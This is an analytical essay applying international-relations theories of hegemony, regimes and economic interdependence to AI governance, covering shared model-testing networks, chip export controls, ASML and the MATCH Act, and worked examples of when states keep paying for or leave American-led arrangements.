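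Kindleberger wrote in 1988 that governments had handled war debts, exchange rates and tariffs better after the Second World War than after the First, and that economists' greater knowledge might be responsible as well as American leadership. If governments did better simply because they had learned from their mistakes, they could still apply those lessons after the leading state declined.

The evidence from international monetary systems is mixed too. According to Cohen, the economist Barry Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* examines how the gold standard, the interwar system and the postwar system each began, operated and broke down, and finds evidence both for and against the theory.

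The survival of American-led institutions in the 1970s and 1980s is weak evidence against hegemonic stability theory, because American power declined less than it seemed to at the time. Cohen notes that the United States produced a third of the world's output in 1950 and less than a quarter 25 years later. But much of this fall came from the recovery of countries damaged by the war, and most of the downward trends had levelled off by the end of the 1980s. Susan Strange argued in 1987 that America's lost hegemony was a myth, and Krasner and Keohane both eventually conceded that they had exaggerated the decline. In the worked example's terms, the United States may never have fallen below the share at which it would stop paying.

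A different objection doesn't depend on how far America declined. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, pointed out that some institutions outlast others that deal with the same issue. They all exist under the same distribution of power, so it can't explain the difference. He also noted that there were far more regimes in his own time than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly the hegemon. Applying the theory to AI therefore requires looking at what each arrangement provides as well as at America's share of world power.

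### Which AI governance functions are public goods?

Snidal argued that both strands of the theory depend on the assumptions that the regime provides a public good and that states cannot act together to supply what the hegemon supplied. Keohane disputed the second assumption, arguing that a small group of states could share the cost. Snidal's models suggest that a hegemon's decline may even leave the world better off.

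In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Gowa reports that critics challenged the second assumption for trade, though she thinks they overstated their case. A country can open its market to one partner and close it to another, so market access is excludable. The table assesses whether AI governance is also excludable and whether one state's use of it leaves less for others.

| Function | Can the supplier keep a state out? | Does one state's use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
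|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods for testing models | No | No | Public |
| Published warnings about incidents | No | No | Public |
| Warnings to selected governments | Yes | No | Excludable |
| Access to a model before release | Yes | Very little | Excludable |
| AI chips | Mostly | Yes | Excludable |
| Seats at a meeting | Yes | Very little | Excludable |

Once a testing centre publishes a method for checking whether a model can help hackers, any government can use the method. But publishing the test questions can spoil the test. If the questions are kept private, as Scale AI's chemistry questions are, the American government's testing centre can share them with some partners and not with others.

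A government can publish a warning about a flaw in a widely used model or share it only with governments it trusts. Publishing the warning helps every other government, but it may also help attackers, so the government might prefer to restrict it. The governments it excludes can still get some of the protection, because everyone is safer if the recipients stop an attack that would have spread across borders.

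According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether people can be excluded from a good depends on technology, not logic. A television company can broadcast a programme to everyone in range or send it by cable only to those who pay. Similarly, a laboratory can control who uses a model kept on its own servers, including before release, but it loses that control once it publishes the model's weights. Washington can exclude countries from buying advanced chips, but smuggling makes this less reliable.

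Enforcement is harder to classify because states disagree about whether it is a good at all. If a crackdown on chip smuggling slows China's progress in AI, China does not benefit, but every country that wants this outcome does, whether or not it helped pay for the crackdown. A crackdown on a criminal group that uses AI to attack hospitals would be a public good for many more countries.

### Where the theory applies

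The benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory applies best to the public goods in the table, but some of these are cheap enough to be provided without a hegemon. Suppose a testing method costs 2 to develop and publish and is worth 250 to the world. A state that received only 1% of the benefit would gain 2.5, so it would pay for the method on its own. The theory matters more for expensive public goods, such as a programme to test every powerful model thoroughly and publish the results.

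Testers also need access to American models, so even a cheap public good may depend on something the United States can withhold. But this dependence has little to do with being a hegemon, since Taiwan, which is not a dominant state, has a similar position in making advanced chips.

The benevolent version is much less relevant to excludable goods. A supplier of chips can refuse to deliver until the buyer pays, so nobody has to rely on a hegemon's generosity. The coercive version is more relevant, because a state that controls the chips can use them to make others accept its rules. Its leverage falls when buyers find another supplier, which could happen even if the American economy remained the world's largest.

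Excludable goods can also encourage contributions to public ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Olson's by-product theory, in which a group wins support for its common cause by offering a private benefit to those who contribute. Early trade unions, for example, offered cheap insurance, and they lost some of their appeal when employers began to provide it too. Washington could similarly promise chips to governments that lend experts to a shared testing programme. If China then offered comparable chips without that condition, some governments might recall their experts, and the testing programme could fail because the United States had lost its lead in chips.

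## How could cooperation continue without a dominant state?

If the leading state no longer maintains a regime alone, the other members might still gain enough from it to share the work. Keohane made the best-known version of this argument in *After Hegemony*. He assumed, as his opponents did, that governments are selfish and calculating, and tried to show that they would still have reasons to keep an institution going after its founder weakens.

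Keohane used the word "cooperation" narrowly, to mean that governments in actual or potential conflict adjust their policies to each other. For example, two governments cooperate if each would like its own laboratories to release models quickly but both agree to delay releases for testing. Keohane called it harmony when governments' policies already suit one another and need no adjustment.

### Why keeping an institution is easier than creating one

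Keohane illustrated the problem with a paint factory whose soot dirties the clothes at a laundry. Indoor drying would cost the laundry $20,000, while stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the owners would find the cheaper solution even if the law let the factory pollute. The laundry could pay the factory $15,000 to clean up, and each would be $5,000 better off. If governments could bargain like this, they would strike every deal that benefited them all, with no need for a hegemon or an institution.

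But Coase's argument requires perfect information, no transaction costs, and a legal system that settles who is liable. Governments bargain under none of these conditions, so they miss many deals that would benefit them. Keohane thought they build regimes to partly make up for this by improving information and reducing transaction costs. He didn't expect regimes to supply the missing legal system, because sovereign states can overturn any rule.

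Bargaining gets easier once governments have agreed on basic rules and a place to meet, because they don't have to renegotiate these for each new issue. A network with rules for sharing test results can add a test for a new danger with little work beyond writing the test. When a regime covers several issues, governments can also more easily compensate one that loses on one issue with a concession on another.

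Governments negotiating an agreement have an information problem like that of a used-car buyer, who knows less than the seller and may turn down a good car for fear of getting a bad one. Regimes help by setting standards for judging a government's conduct and by bringing officials into regular contact, so that they learn what their counterparts intend. Keohane thought open governments had an advantage here. Foreigners can follow their internal arguments, partly through the kind of leaks that American officials complained about, and so can better judge whether they will keep their word.

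Regimes also make it more damaging for a government to break a promise. Suppose a country's makers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. An import quota might seem worthwhile on its own, but it would break the trade regime's rules, and other members might respond by closing their markets to the country's semiconductors. Keohane didn't rely much on such retaliation, because it harms the government that retaliates. He noted that governments had used the retaliation provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade only once, and ineffectively. He thought reputation mattered more, since a government known for breaking rules will find it harder to get good terms in its next negotiation.

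Governments enjoy these advantages only once a regime exists. The founders have to negotiate without the information and trust that the regime will later provide, so creating one often takes a hegemon or a crisis. Keohane illustrated this with a model of colluding companies borrowed from the economist Oliver Williamson. In the model, a group settles at either a high or a low level of cooperation, and it needs much better conditions to reach the high level than to stay there. Conditions can therefore become much worse than they were at the founding before cooperation collapses.

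Keohane drew some evidence from the 1970s. The trade and monetary regimes weakened, and the United States itself broke the monetary rules in August 1971. Yet the volume of rich countries' exports fell only in the severe recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. When Washington protected its manufacturers, it often negotiated "voluntary" limits with exporting countries, even though quotas were simpler and kept more of the profit at home. It seems to have done so to avoid openly breaking a rule.

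Keohane expected a long lag between American decline and the disruption of the postwar regimes because their institutions were, by historical standards, extremely well developed. The AI testing network has existed for only about two years, so its members have less to lose by abandoning it. Some of their work also becomes outdated quickly, since a test is of little use once every new model passes it. The testers' working relationships and their procedures for agreeing on new tests should last longer.

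Research sharing between governments also fails if the strong states stay out. Keohane pointed out that weak states are often the keenest to take part because they have much to gain and little to give. He cited a study suggesting that commercial and national rivalries had blocked much of the research cooperation at the International Energy Agency, which was founded by oil-importing countries. An AI testing network could have the same problem if governments without leading laboratories wanted the findings but governments with such laboratories preferred not to share them.

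### A small group in place of the leader

Even when bargaining is easier, someone still has to pay for a testing laboratory. Snidal argued that a small group of states could pay together. He analysed what theorists call a k-group, the smallest set of states that gains from supplying a public good even if all others contribute nothing. A k-group has only one member when a hegemon would pay for the good alone.

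In the earlier example, a testing system cost 100 a year and was worth 250 to the world. A leader with a 35% share gained only 87.5, so it stopped paying for the system alone. If it has two partners, with shares of 20% and 15%, the three together gain 175, or 75 more than the cost. If they divide the cost in proportion to their shares, the leader pays 50 and the partners pay about 29 and 21. The leader's net gain is 37.5, more than the 25 it would have gained by paying for everything when its share was 50%.

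The leader and either partner would be enough, because even the leader and the smaller partner gain 125. Without the leader, the two partners gain only 87.5, which is not enough.

The version of the example with ten separate tests shows how a hegemon's decline could leave states better off as a group, as Snidal's models suggested. Each test costs 10, and their values to the world run from 43 down to 7. A hegemon with a 50% share pays for the six tests worth at least 20. The group of three, with a 70% share, pays for the eight tests worth at least 14.3, which raises the world's net benefit from 138 to 152.

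The hegemon could have formed a larger group at the height of its power, but other states had little reason to join while they expected it to contribute anyway. That expectation faded as the hegemon declined. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation, but they thought his defence of the claim was ill-founded and offered a different model to support it.

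The G7 is a possible k-group. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* calls such a set of powers a "group hegemon" and argues that its members need strength, worldwide interests and an institution that shapes their behaviour. Without the institution, they would face the usual problems of mistrust and broken promises.

### Will the members keep paying?

Even when a group of governments gains from a testing system, each would prefer to let the others pay for it. Keohane argued that governments can still cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats can lose the benefits of cooperation later.

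Suppose the members pay for the laboratory at the end of each year, so nobody notices a missed payment until that year's tests are finished. If anyone fails to pay, the group permanently stops supplying the tests. The member with a 20% share gets a benefit of 50 each year and pays 28.6, so it gains 21.4 every year that it keeps paying. If it cheats, it gains 50 once and nothing afterwards.

The choice depends on how much the government cares about the future. Its discount factor, written δ, is the value it puts now on receiving one unit next year. A gain of 21.4 every year is worth 21.4/(1 − δ) in total, so paying is at least as good as cheating if

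21.4/(1 − δ) ≥ 50, or δ ≥ 28.6/50 ≈ 0.57.

The threshold is the same for all three members, because each pays the same fraction of its benefit, 100/175.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the arrangement will continue. A patient government might value next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. If it thinks the system has a 30% chance of ending next year for some unrelated reason, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.67. That would still be high enough for the group of three.

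The table applies the same calculation to different kinds of decline and withdrawal.

| Situation | Shares of the paying states | Joint benefit | Net gain after paying 100 | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and both partners pay | 35%, 20%, 15% | 175 | 75 | 0.57 |
| Leader declines and partners gain its lost share | 25%, 25%, 20% | 175 | 75 | 0.57 |
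| Leader declines and outsiders gain its lost share | 25%, 20%, 15% | 150 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Leader withdraws and partners stay the same size | 20%, 15% | 87.5 | −12.5 | None |
| Leader withdraws after partners have grown | 25%, 20% | 112.5 | 12.5 | 0.89 |

A regime can therefore survive its leader's decline but still fail if the leader withdraws and takes away its whole contribution at once. A declining leader has less reason to contribute, but the group as a whole may still have enough reason to sustain the regime.

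The effect of the leader's decline also depends on who gains the share it loses. If its partners gain it, the group is as strong as before and any two members can now supply the good, which would leave the regime better prepared for a later withdrawal. If outsiders gain it, the partners remain just as dependent on the leader. For an American-led regime, growth in Japan or Britain would therefore help in this way, but growth in China would not unless China joined.

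The two larger partners in the last row could only just carry on. They would stop if the cost rose by more than 12.5%, or if there were a 30% chance that the system was about to end. Suppose negotiating and setting up the testing system costs 200. Ignoring discounting, the original group would recover that in under three years, but the two partners would need 16. They would probably never create the regime themselves, but they would gain by keeping one that already existed.

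The calculation assumes that the group would carry out its threat to stop permanently, which is doubtful. If the 15% state stopped paying, the other two would still gain 137.5 at a cost of 100, so they would be tempted to continue without it. The small state might foresee this and stop paying.

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models this difficulty using repeated contributions to a public good. In the model, the leading state chooses which states should contribute and how much. A small state has more reason than a large one to free-ride because its contribution adds little to the total. The leader can deter it only by threatening to stop production for a while, but a very large leader would lose so much by stopping that other states don't believe the threat.

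Stone and colleagues give foreign aid as an example. The United States provided it almost alone in the early Cold War, when a threat to stop would not have been credible. Once its allies' economies had grown, the United States could make its contributions depend on what they gave, and it pushed to create the OECD partly for that purpose.

They then simulated thousands of worlds with leaders of different sizes. In worlds with many small states, participation widened as the leader shrank. The contributors other than the leader had 32% of the other states' combined capability when the leader was largest and 44% when it was smallest. But a smaller leader also asked each contributor for less effort. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that the amount of the public good fell by more than a third, although total capability in the model fell by only about 12%. Such a regime would have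 more contributors but do less, so judging it by its membership would overstate its health.

Two of the model's assumptions limit how far its results apply to an American-led regime. First, all contributors have to make the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that every state would take part if the leader could set a separate quota for each country. Second, and more importantly, the leader never leaves. It always chooses the group and organises the punishment, however small it becomes, so the results apply to a leader's decline but not to its withdrawal.

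### Cheating that nobody sees

Repeated meetings discourage cheating only if governments find out about it. In the example, governments discovered cheating after one year. If it takes them two years, a cheat enjoys the benefit twice before the others react, and the discount factor the group needs rises from 0.57 to 0.76. With a four-year delay, it rises to 0.87. The two partners who carry on without the leader would need 0.94 with a two-year delay and 0.97 with a four-year one. If nobody ever finds out, even the most patient government gains by cheating.

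Stone and colleagues model an institution as an investment that cuts the time a free-rider goes unpunished from two periods to one. In their model, the institution leads more states to contribute and each to contribute more. However, only a large enough leader finds it worth building. If that is right, the best time to build a monitoring system is before the leader declines.

Some promises in an AI agreement are easier to check than others. Other members can easily see whether a government has paid its dues, sent experts or published a report. They can also see when a model is released to the public, and ask why it came out without the agreed test. It is much harder to tell whether a laboratory left its worst results out of a report or is using an untested model internally.

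Limits on training would be even harder to check. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, but an observer can't easily tell whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Even counting chips is difficult. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest.

Governments may also break their promises without knowing it, because private companies do most AI development. A company could hide a dangerous result from its own government as well as from foreigners. Keohane's theory allows for governments that make commitments they can't carry out, but his remedy depends on others being able to observe the failure. In a footnote, he accepted that reputation gives governments a reason to obey the rules only when actions aren't secret and others can still retaliate effectively.

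Secrecy does the most damage to promises about what laboratories do in private. A regime that shares testing methods can work despite considerable secrecy, because each member can try the methods itself. A treaty to stop training certain models would need inspectors or some other way to verify compliance.

A government might also cheat to gain a decisive lead. The example assumes that a cheat loses the benefits of cooperation in every later year, but a government that expected a secret project to put it permanently ahead might not care about losing them, or about its reputation. Even a mistaken belief that such a lead is achievable could give a government this reason to cheat.

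### When a rival gains more

The explanation so far assumes that each government cares only about its own gain. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that Keohane and others had misunderstood why cooperation is difficult. Governments do worry about cheating, but Grieco thought they also worry that a partner will gain more than they do and use the advantage against them later. A government with this worry might reject a deal that would make it richer, even if it were certain that everyone would keep their promises.

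This could happen in the testing system. Suppose a rival with a 20% share stays outside the group. It gains 50 a year from the published tests and pays nothing, while the member of the same size has a net gain of 21.4. If that member counts each unit its rival gains as a loss of half a unit to itself, it is 3.6 worse off with the system and would rather the laboratory closed. The leader has a net gain of 37.5, so it would still come out 12.5 ahead by the same calculation.

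The members could keep the tests from the rival, but then they would be safer only from their own models. If a poorly tested model in the rival country could cause a disaster abroad, they might want the rival to have the tests. Governments should therefore worry less about relative gains when sharing tests that prevent accidents than when sharing knowledge that also helps build stronger models. Some research both prevents accidents and helps build stronger models, and governments may disagree about which effect is larger.

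Snidal replied to Grieco in the early 1990s that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. When there are several, a government that refuses a good deal because one partner would gain slightly more may fall behind the others that accept it. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Snidal and Robert Powell, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument.

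For AI, both could be right about different groups of states. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, so each has good reason to watch the other's relative gains. Grieco's objection is therefore strong against a regime that depends on both of them, but weaker against a testing network of American allies. Canada, for example, would probably not refuse a useful test just because Australia might learn more from it.

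### Leaders that bind themselves

Keohane and Snidal explain how members could keep cooperating after a leader declines, and G. John Ikenberry explains why a leader might prepare for its decline in advance. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry asked why America's alliances kept their influence after the Soviet threat disappeared, when many realists had expected them to lose it. He thought the realists had overlooked how institutions bind the states that join them.

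He developed the argument in *After Victory* (2001), a book about the settlements after major wars. A state that has just won such a war could use its strength to take what it wants, or it could accept limits on its power in return for other states' agreement to rules that suit it. Because its advantage won't last, it has reason to give up some gains now for an order that may still serve it when it is weaker. Weaker states may accept the bargain because they fear that the leader will otherwise dominate or abandon them.

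Ikenberry argues that a leader is most able to make this bargain when it is furthest ahead, and that democracies can make it more convincingly than other states. By this reasoning, the United States should seek binding AI rules while it still has most of the world's AI computing power.

In Stone and colleagues' model, by contrast, a very large leader prefers to exclude states that don't contribute, as long as excluding them does the leader little harm. They argue that the United States supported open institutions after 1945 because it needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union and would have hurt itself by excluding them. If they are right, the United States is more likely to bargain country by country over chips, which it can withhold fairly easily, than over safety research that is useful only when many countries adopt it.

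Even if a leading state signs binding rules, it may not obey them. *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (Schweller, 2001) praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. The Iraq War was a difficult case for Ikenberry's argument because the United States invaded in 2003 despite the opposition of close allies. *Reflections on After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) revisited the argument in light of that war and the rise of China. Today's AI arrangements restrain the United States even less. For example, membership of the testing network didn't stop Washington from blocking British testers' early access to American models.

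In the mid-1990s, John Mearsheimer objected more broadly that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. He argued that strong states create them to serve their interests and ignore them when those interests change. His critics asked why governments would then invest so much in institutions. Mearsheimer attributed this to ideology, at least among American policymakers, who he thought disliked realism too much to see that institutions mattered little.

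The worked example supports part of Mearsheimer's case. Whether a group can supply the testing system depends only on its members' shares and the cost. If the leader withdraws and the remaining partners gain 87.5 from a system that costs 100, better information won't make them pay for it.

Under the same distribution of power, cooperation can survive or break down depending on how quickly an institution exposes cheating. Suppose the two larger partners continue the testing system alone, and each has a discount factor of 0.9. If their institution exposes cheating within a year, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.89, so they can continue. If exposure takes two years, cooperation requires at least 0.94 and breaks down.

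## What keeps dependent states inside, and what makes them hedge?

A group that could keep a regime going will do so only while its members prefer staying to leaving. Leaving can hurt a government that relies on American chips or models, but so can staying if Washington might one day cut it off. Many governments hedge by staying in while keeping ties with a rival power or building substitutes, so that they don't depend on one supplier.

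### Reasons to stay

The simplest reason to stay is direct gain. A member gets test results, warnings or chips that it couldn't get as cheaply elsewhere.

Some companies and agencies inside each country also come to depend on the regime. A firm that sells equipment to American data centres, or an agency whose budget depends on a joint testing programme, will lobby against a quarrel with Washington. They may win even if the country would gain by leaving, because they have a lot to lose while the gains would be spread thinly among everyone else.

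Shared standards become harder to leave as more governments adopt them. If ten governments accept test results in the same format, a laboratory can run a test once and send the results to all ten. A government that dislikes the format will still hesitate to be the first to abandon it.

Sunk costs can influence states less directly, through what the money bought, since money already spent shouldn't itself affect a rational decision. For example, engineers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips will be slower on Huawei's, so a country that switches has to pay for retraining.

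Finally, a government may dislike a regime but stay in it because the alternatives are worse. It will behave much like a satisfied member until it gets a better offer, so its attendance at meetings is weak evidence of its loyalty.

### How trade becomes influence

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explained how dependence gives one state power over another. The book received almost no attention at first, according to Eichengreen, but has returned to prominence with the revival of geoeconomics, the study of how states use trade for strategic advantage.

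Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade makes a state more powerful. The supply effect is that imports such as oil and metals strengthen its economy and army. The influence effect is that it gains power over partners that would suffer if the trade stopped. His main example was Nazi Germany, which bought farm produce from south-eastern Europe, often at high prices. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, but Bulgaria for less than 2% of Germany's. A break that ruined many Bulgarian farmers would hardly have affected Germany. Germany didn't need to threaten those farmers, because they already had reason to want good relations.

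Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye added a distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how much and how quickly a disruption hurts a country before its government has time to adjust. Vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the government has adjusted as well as it can. Suppose two countries rent all their computing power from American cloud companies. If the service stopped, hospitals and banks in both would be in trouble the same day, so the countries are equally sensitive. But if one could bring spare data centres into use within a month and the other would need five years to build them, the second is far more vulnerable and has less hope of waiting out a threat.

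Liu and Yang (2025) built a measure of this kind of power from about 20 years of trade data. It compares how much two countries depend on imports from each other and gives more weight to products that are hard to replace. They found that when relations between countries worsen, governments adjust their trade to build up power before the next dispute. A state's current dependence therefore doesn't reliably predict how dependent it will be once it expects trouble.

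Hirschman came to a similar view of his own early work. In a later essay, *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that a dependent country tends to pay much more attention to the relationship than the dominant one does. It may therefore work harder to escape the relationship than the dominant country works to keep it.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Hirschman looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at whole networks in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that many economic networks end up, without anyone having to plan it, with a few hubs that almost everyone uses. For example, a bank that needs to send payment instructions will join the system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank.

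A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

The United States and its allies used both effects with SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. They obtained information about other countries' transactions and cut Iranian banks off. On the internet, Washington collected huge amounts of data from American companies. But it thought an open internet was good for American business, and it didn't have the legal machinery to make those companies exclude other countries. A government therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub. Some markets have no hub to exploit. Oil, for example, has so many buyers and sellers that no single point controls the trade.

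AI companies that run models on their own servers have both kinds of power over their users, because they can identify them and refuse to serve them. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) describes reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had experimented with identifying China-based users of its coding assistant.

Farrell and Newman don't think such power lasts indefinitely. States stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose from it, and a state that fears being cut off has reason to look for a way out. They agree with the political scientist Daniel Drezner that a new network would most plausibly form if American allies defected. Western European governments control some important hubs and could credibly build others, which few of America's rivals can do.

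### Who controls the AI supply chain?

The table shows the main stages of the AI supply chain and the governments best placed to deny access at each one.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Who can deny access | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Chinese refiners | China | New refineries elsewhere |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Older machines, at a higher cost per chip |
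| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | Less advanced Chinese factories |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei's chips |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | National data centres |
| Closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. ASML relies on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The United States has leverage over ASML because ASML's machines contain American parts. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington also claims authority over some goods made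 abroad with American technology.

That rule gives Washington power over fabrication as well. TSMC's factories are mostly in Taiwan, but they use American equipment, and when the United States tightened the rule in 2020, TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, which had been one of its largest customers. The United States has more direct control over chip designers. Nvidia is an American company, and most of the world's chip designers use software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence or from a US-based subsidiary of Siemens.

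Cut-offs take effect at very different speeds. A cloud or model company can shut out a customer within minutes. A chip that has already been delivered keeps working, so an export ban hurts only when the customer needs more or better chips. Lithography machines are somewhere in between. IO+ reports that Chinese factories' yields, the share of chips that work, would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines. In Keohane and Nye's terms, a country is most sensitive to losing cloud services, because that loss takes effect fastest, and most vulnerable to losing lithography, because a second ASML would be much harder to build than data centres.

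China's main chokepoint is rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some are used in the powerful magnets in the motors of chipmaking machines and hard drives. The ores are found in many countries, but China does about 90% of the refining. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the restrictions in July as the dispute eased. That October, Beijing announced that it would require licences even for some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, a rule much like America's own. After Trump and Xi met, Beijing suspended the rule for a year.

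Japan's experience suggests how long it takes to escape such a chokepoint. After China held back rare-earth shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian supplier, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Over the next decade or so, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%, which left Japan less vulnerable but still dependent.

### When should a member leave?

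These numbers are invented. Suppose a country gains 10 a year as a member of an American-led regime. If Washington cuts it off, it ends that year 20 worse off, with a loss of 10 instead of a gain of 10. If the chance of a cut-off in any year is *p*, membership is worth 10 − 20*p* on average. The alternative is to leave and use other suppliers, which would be worth 3 a year after the costs of switching. The country should stay as long as

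10 − 20*p* > 3, or *p* < 35%.

Suppose a rival's chips then improve, raising the value of the outside option to 8. The country should now stay only while *p*, the chance of a cut-off, is below 10%. If that chance is 20%, the country would have stayed before but would now leave, even though the regime is just as useful and Washington is no less reliable.

A country with poor alternatives will tolerate a lot. If the chance of a cut-off is 35% each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 88%. Even at 10% a year, it is 41%.

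Hedging gives the country a third choice. Suppose a backup system costs 1 a year and halves the harm from a cut-off. Membership with a backup is then worth 9 − 10*p*, which is more than membership without one whenever *p* is above 10%.

| Situation | Value of membership | Value of leaving | Stay while *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, poor alternatives | 10 − 20*p* | 3 | 35% |
| No backup, good alternatives | 10 − 20*p* | 8 | 10% |
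| Backup, poor alternatives | 9 − 10*p* | 3 | 60% |
| Backup, good alternatives | 9 − 10*p* | 8 | 10% |

In the third row, a backup allows a nervous member to stay, even though a leader might see any backup as a sign of disloyalty. But some backups also endanger the regime by making it easier to leave. If the system raised the outside option from 3 to 5.5, the threshold would return to 35%, and if it raised the option further, the country would be more willing to leave than before it hedged. A stock of spare chips mostly reduces the harm from a cut-off. A national chip industry also reduces that harm, but it improves the outside option as well.

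### Allies and chip export controls

The Netherlands is a good test of how allies respond to American pressure because ASML's machines are so hard to replace. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian account based on Reuters, traces events up to 2024. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government effectively barred ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. In 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. A month or so later, the United States unilaterally restricted two more DUV models on the grounds that they contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and in September 2024 the government took over licensing of the two models, using the American wording.

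Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* summed up the change in Dutch export restrictions as "Same rules, a different regulator". American pressure was only one reason for what looks like compliance. The trade minister said she was acting for Dutch security, and the prime minister, a former intelligence chief, had long been sceptical of China's intentions. The decision also gave up little, because Washington could already block those sales. Under the previous prime minister, who worried more about lost trade, the government had sometimes departed from American policy on maintaining machines in China.

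Japan also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. The allies acted through separate national rules, without a body like CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member group that now covers such technologies, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it was unlikely to agree to the controls.

The demands then became more expensive to meet. In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing DUV machines or face American enforcement against their companies. According to IO+, more than 300 ASML systems operate in China, and the company's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. A ban on new sales alone would do less to slow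 China, because its two main memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

The Dutch government has rejected the bill. Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First' tech* reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it against Dutch companies and will consider countermeasures. He complained that the United States still sells some advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies for tighter controls. Xinhua reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers at the end of November.

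Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and have an interest in playing up the quarrel, but they attribute these facts to Western news organisations and named ministers. The ministers weren't rejecting export controls as such. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, offered closer coordination and said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". As of early December 2026, the bill hadn't become law and the existing Dutch controls were still in force. The allies were resisting a more burdensome demand than the ones they had already complied with.

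### Rationing American AI, then selling it

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule to control the spread of AI chips worldwide, dividing countries into three tiers. The closest allies could buy chips fairly freely. Most developing countries were in the second tier, where quotas limited their purchases (Okolo 2026, *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*). Countries in the third tier, those under American embargoes and sanctions, faced a near-total ban. Poland and several other EU members were also in the second tier.

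The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Because the quotas never took full effect, it's impossible to know whether countries would have complied or looked for other suppliers. But Okolo notes that governments kept accommodating Washington after the rule was rescinded. Malaysia, for example, tightened its controls against smuggling chips to China.

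In July 2025 the administration turned to promoting exports. An executive order invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from the government's export-finance agencies. A country that buys such a package gains more from its relationship with the United States, but also has more to lose from a cut-off. Suppose the package raises the annual gain in the worked example from 10 to 14 and the harm from a cut-off from 20 to 30. If the outside option is worth 3, the country's threshold rises only from 35% to about 37%. If the outside option is worth 8, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. The programme should therefore be most effective at keeping countries that already have a good Chinese alternative.

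Okolo doubts that the programme offers what developing countries want. She thinks that selling technology without training local researchers and regulators shows a misunderstanding of what these countries need. The order also calls for the world to adopt American "governance models", although the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for others to copy. Meanwhile, Okolo reports that African researchers increasingly use the Chinese company DeepSeek's models because the models are cheaper. She sees a better American approach in the US government's $90 million investment in Cassava, an African company that builds local computing capacity with Nvidia's technology.

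### Who is building substitutes?

China has gone furthest in hedging. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, several years before the main American controls. According to Farrell and Newman, the US decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 seems to have led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chips, so American coercion probably sped up a policy that already existed.

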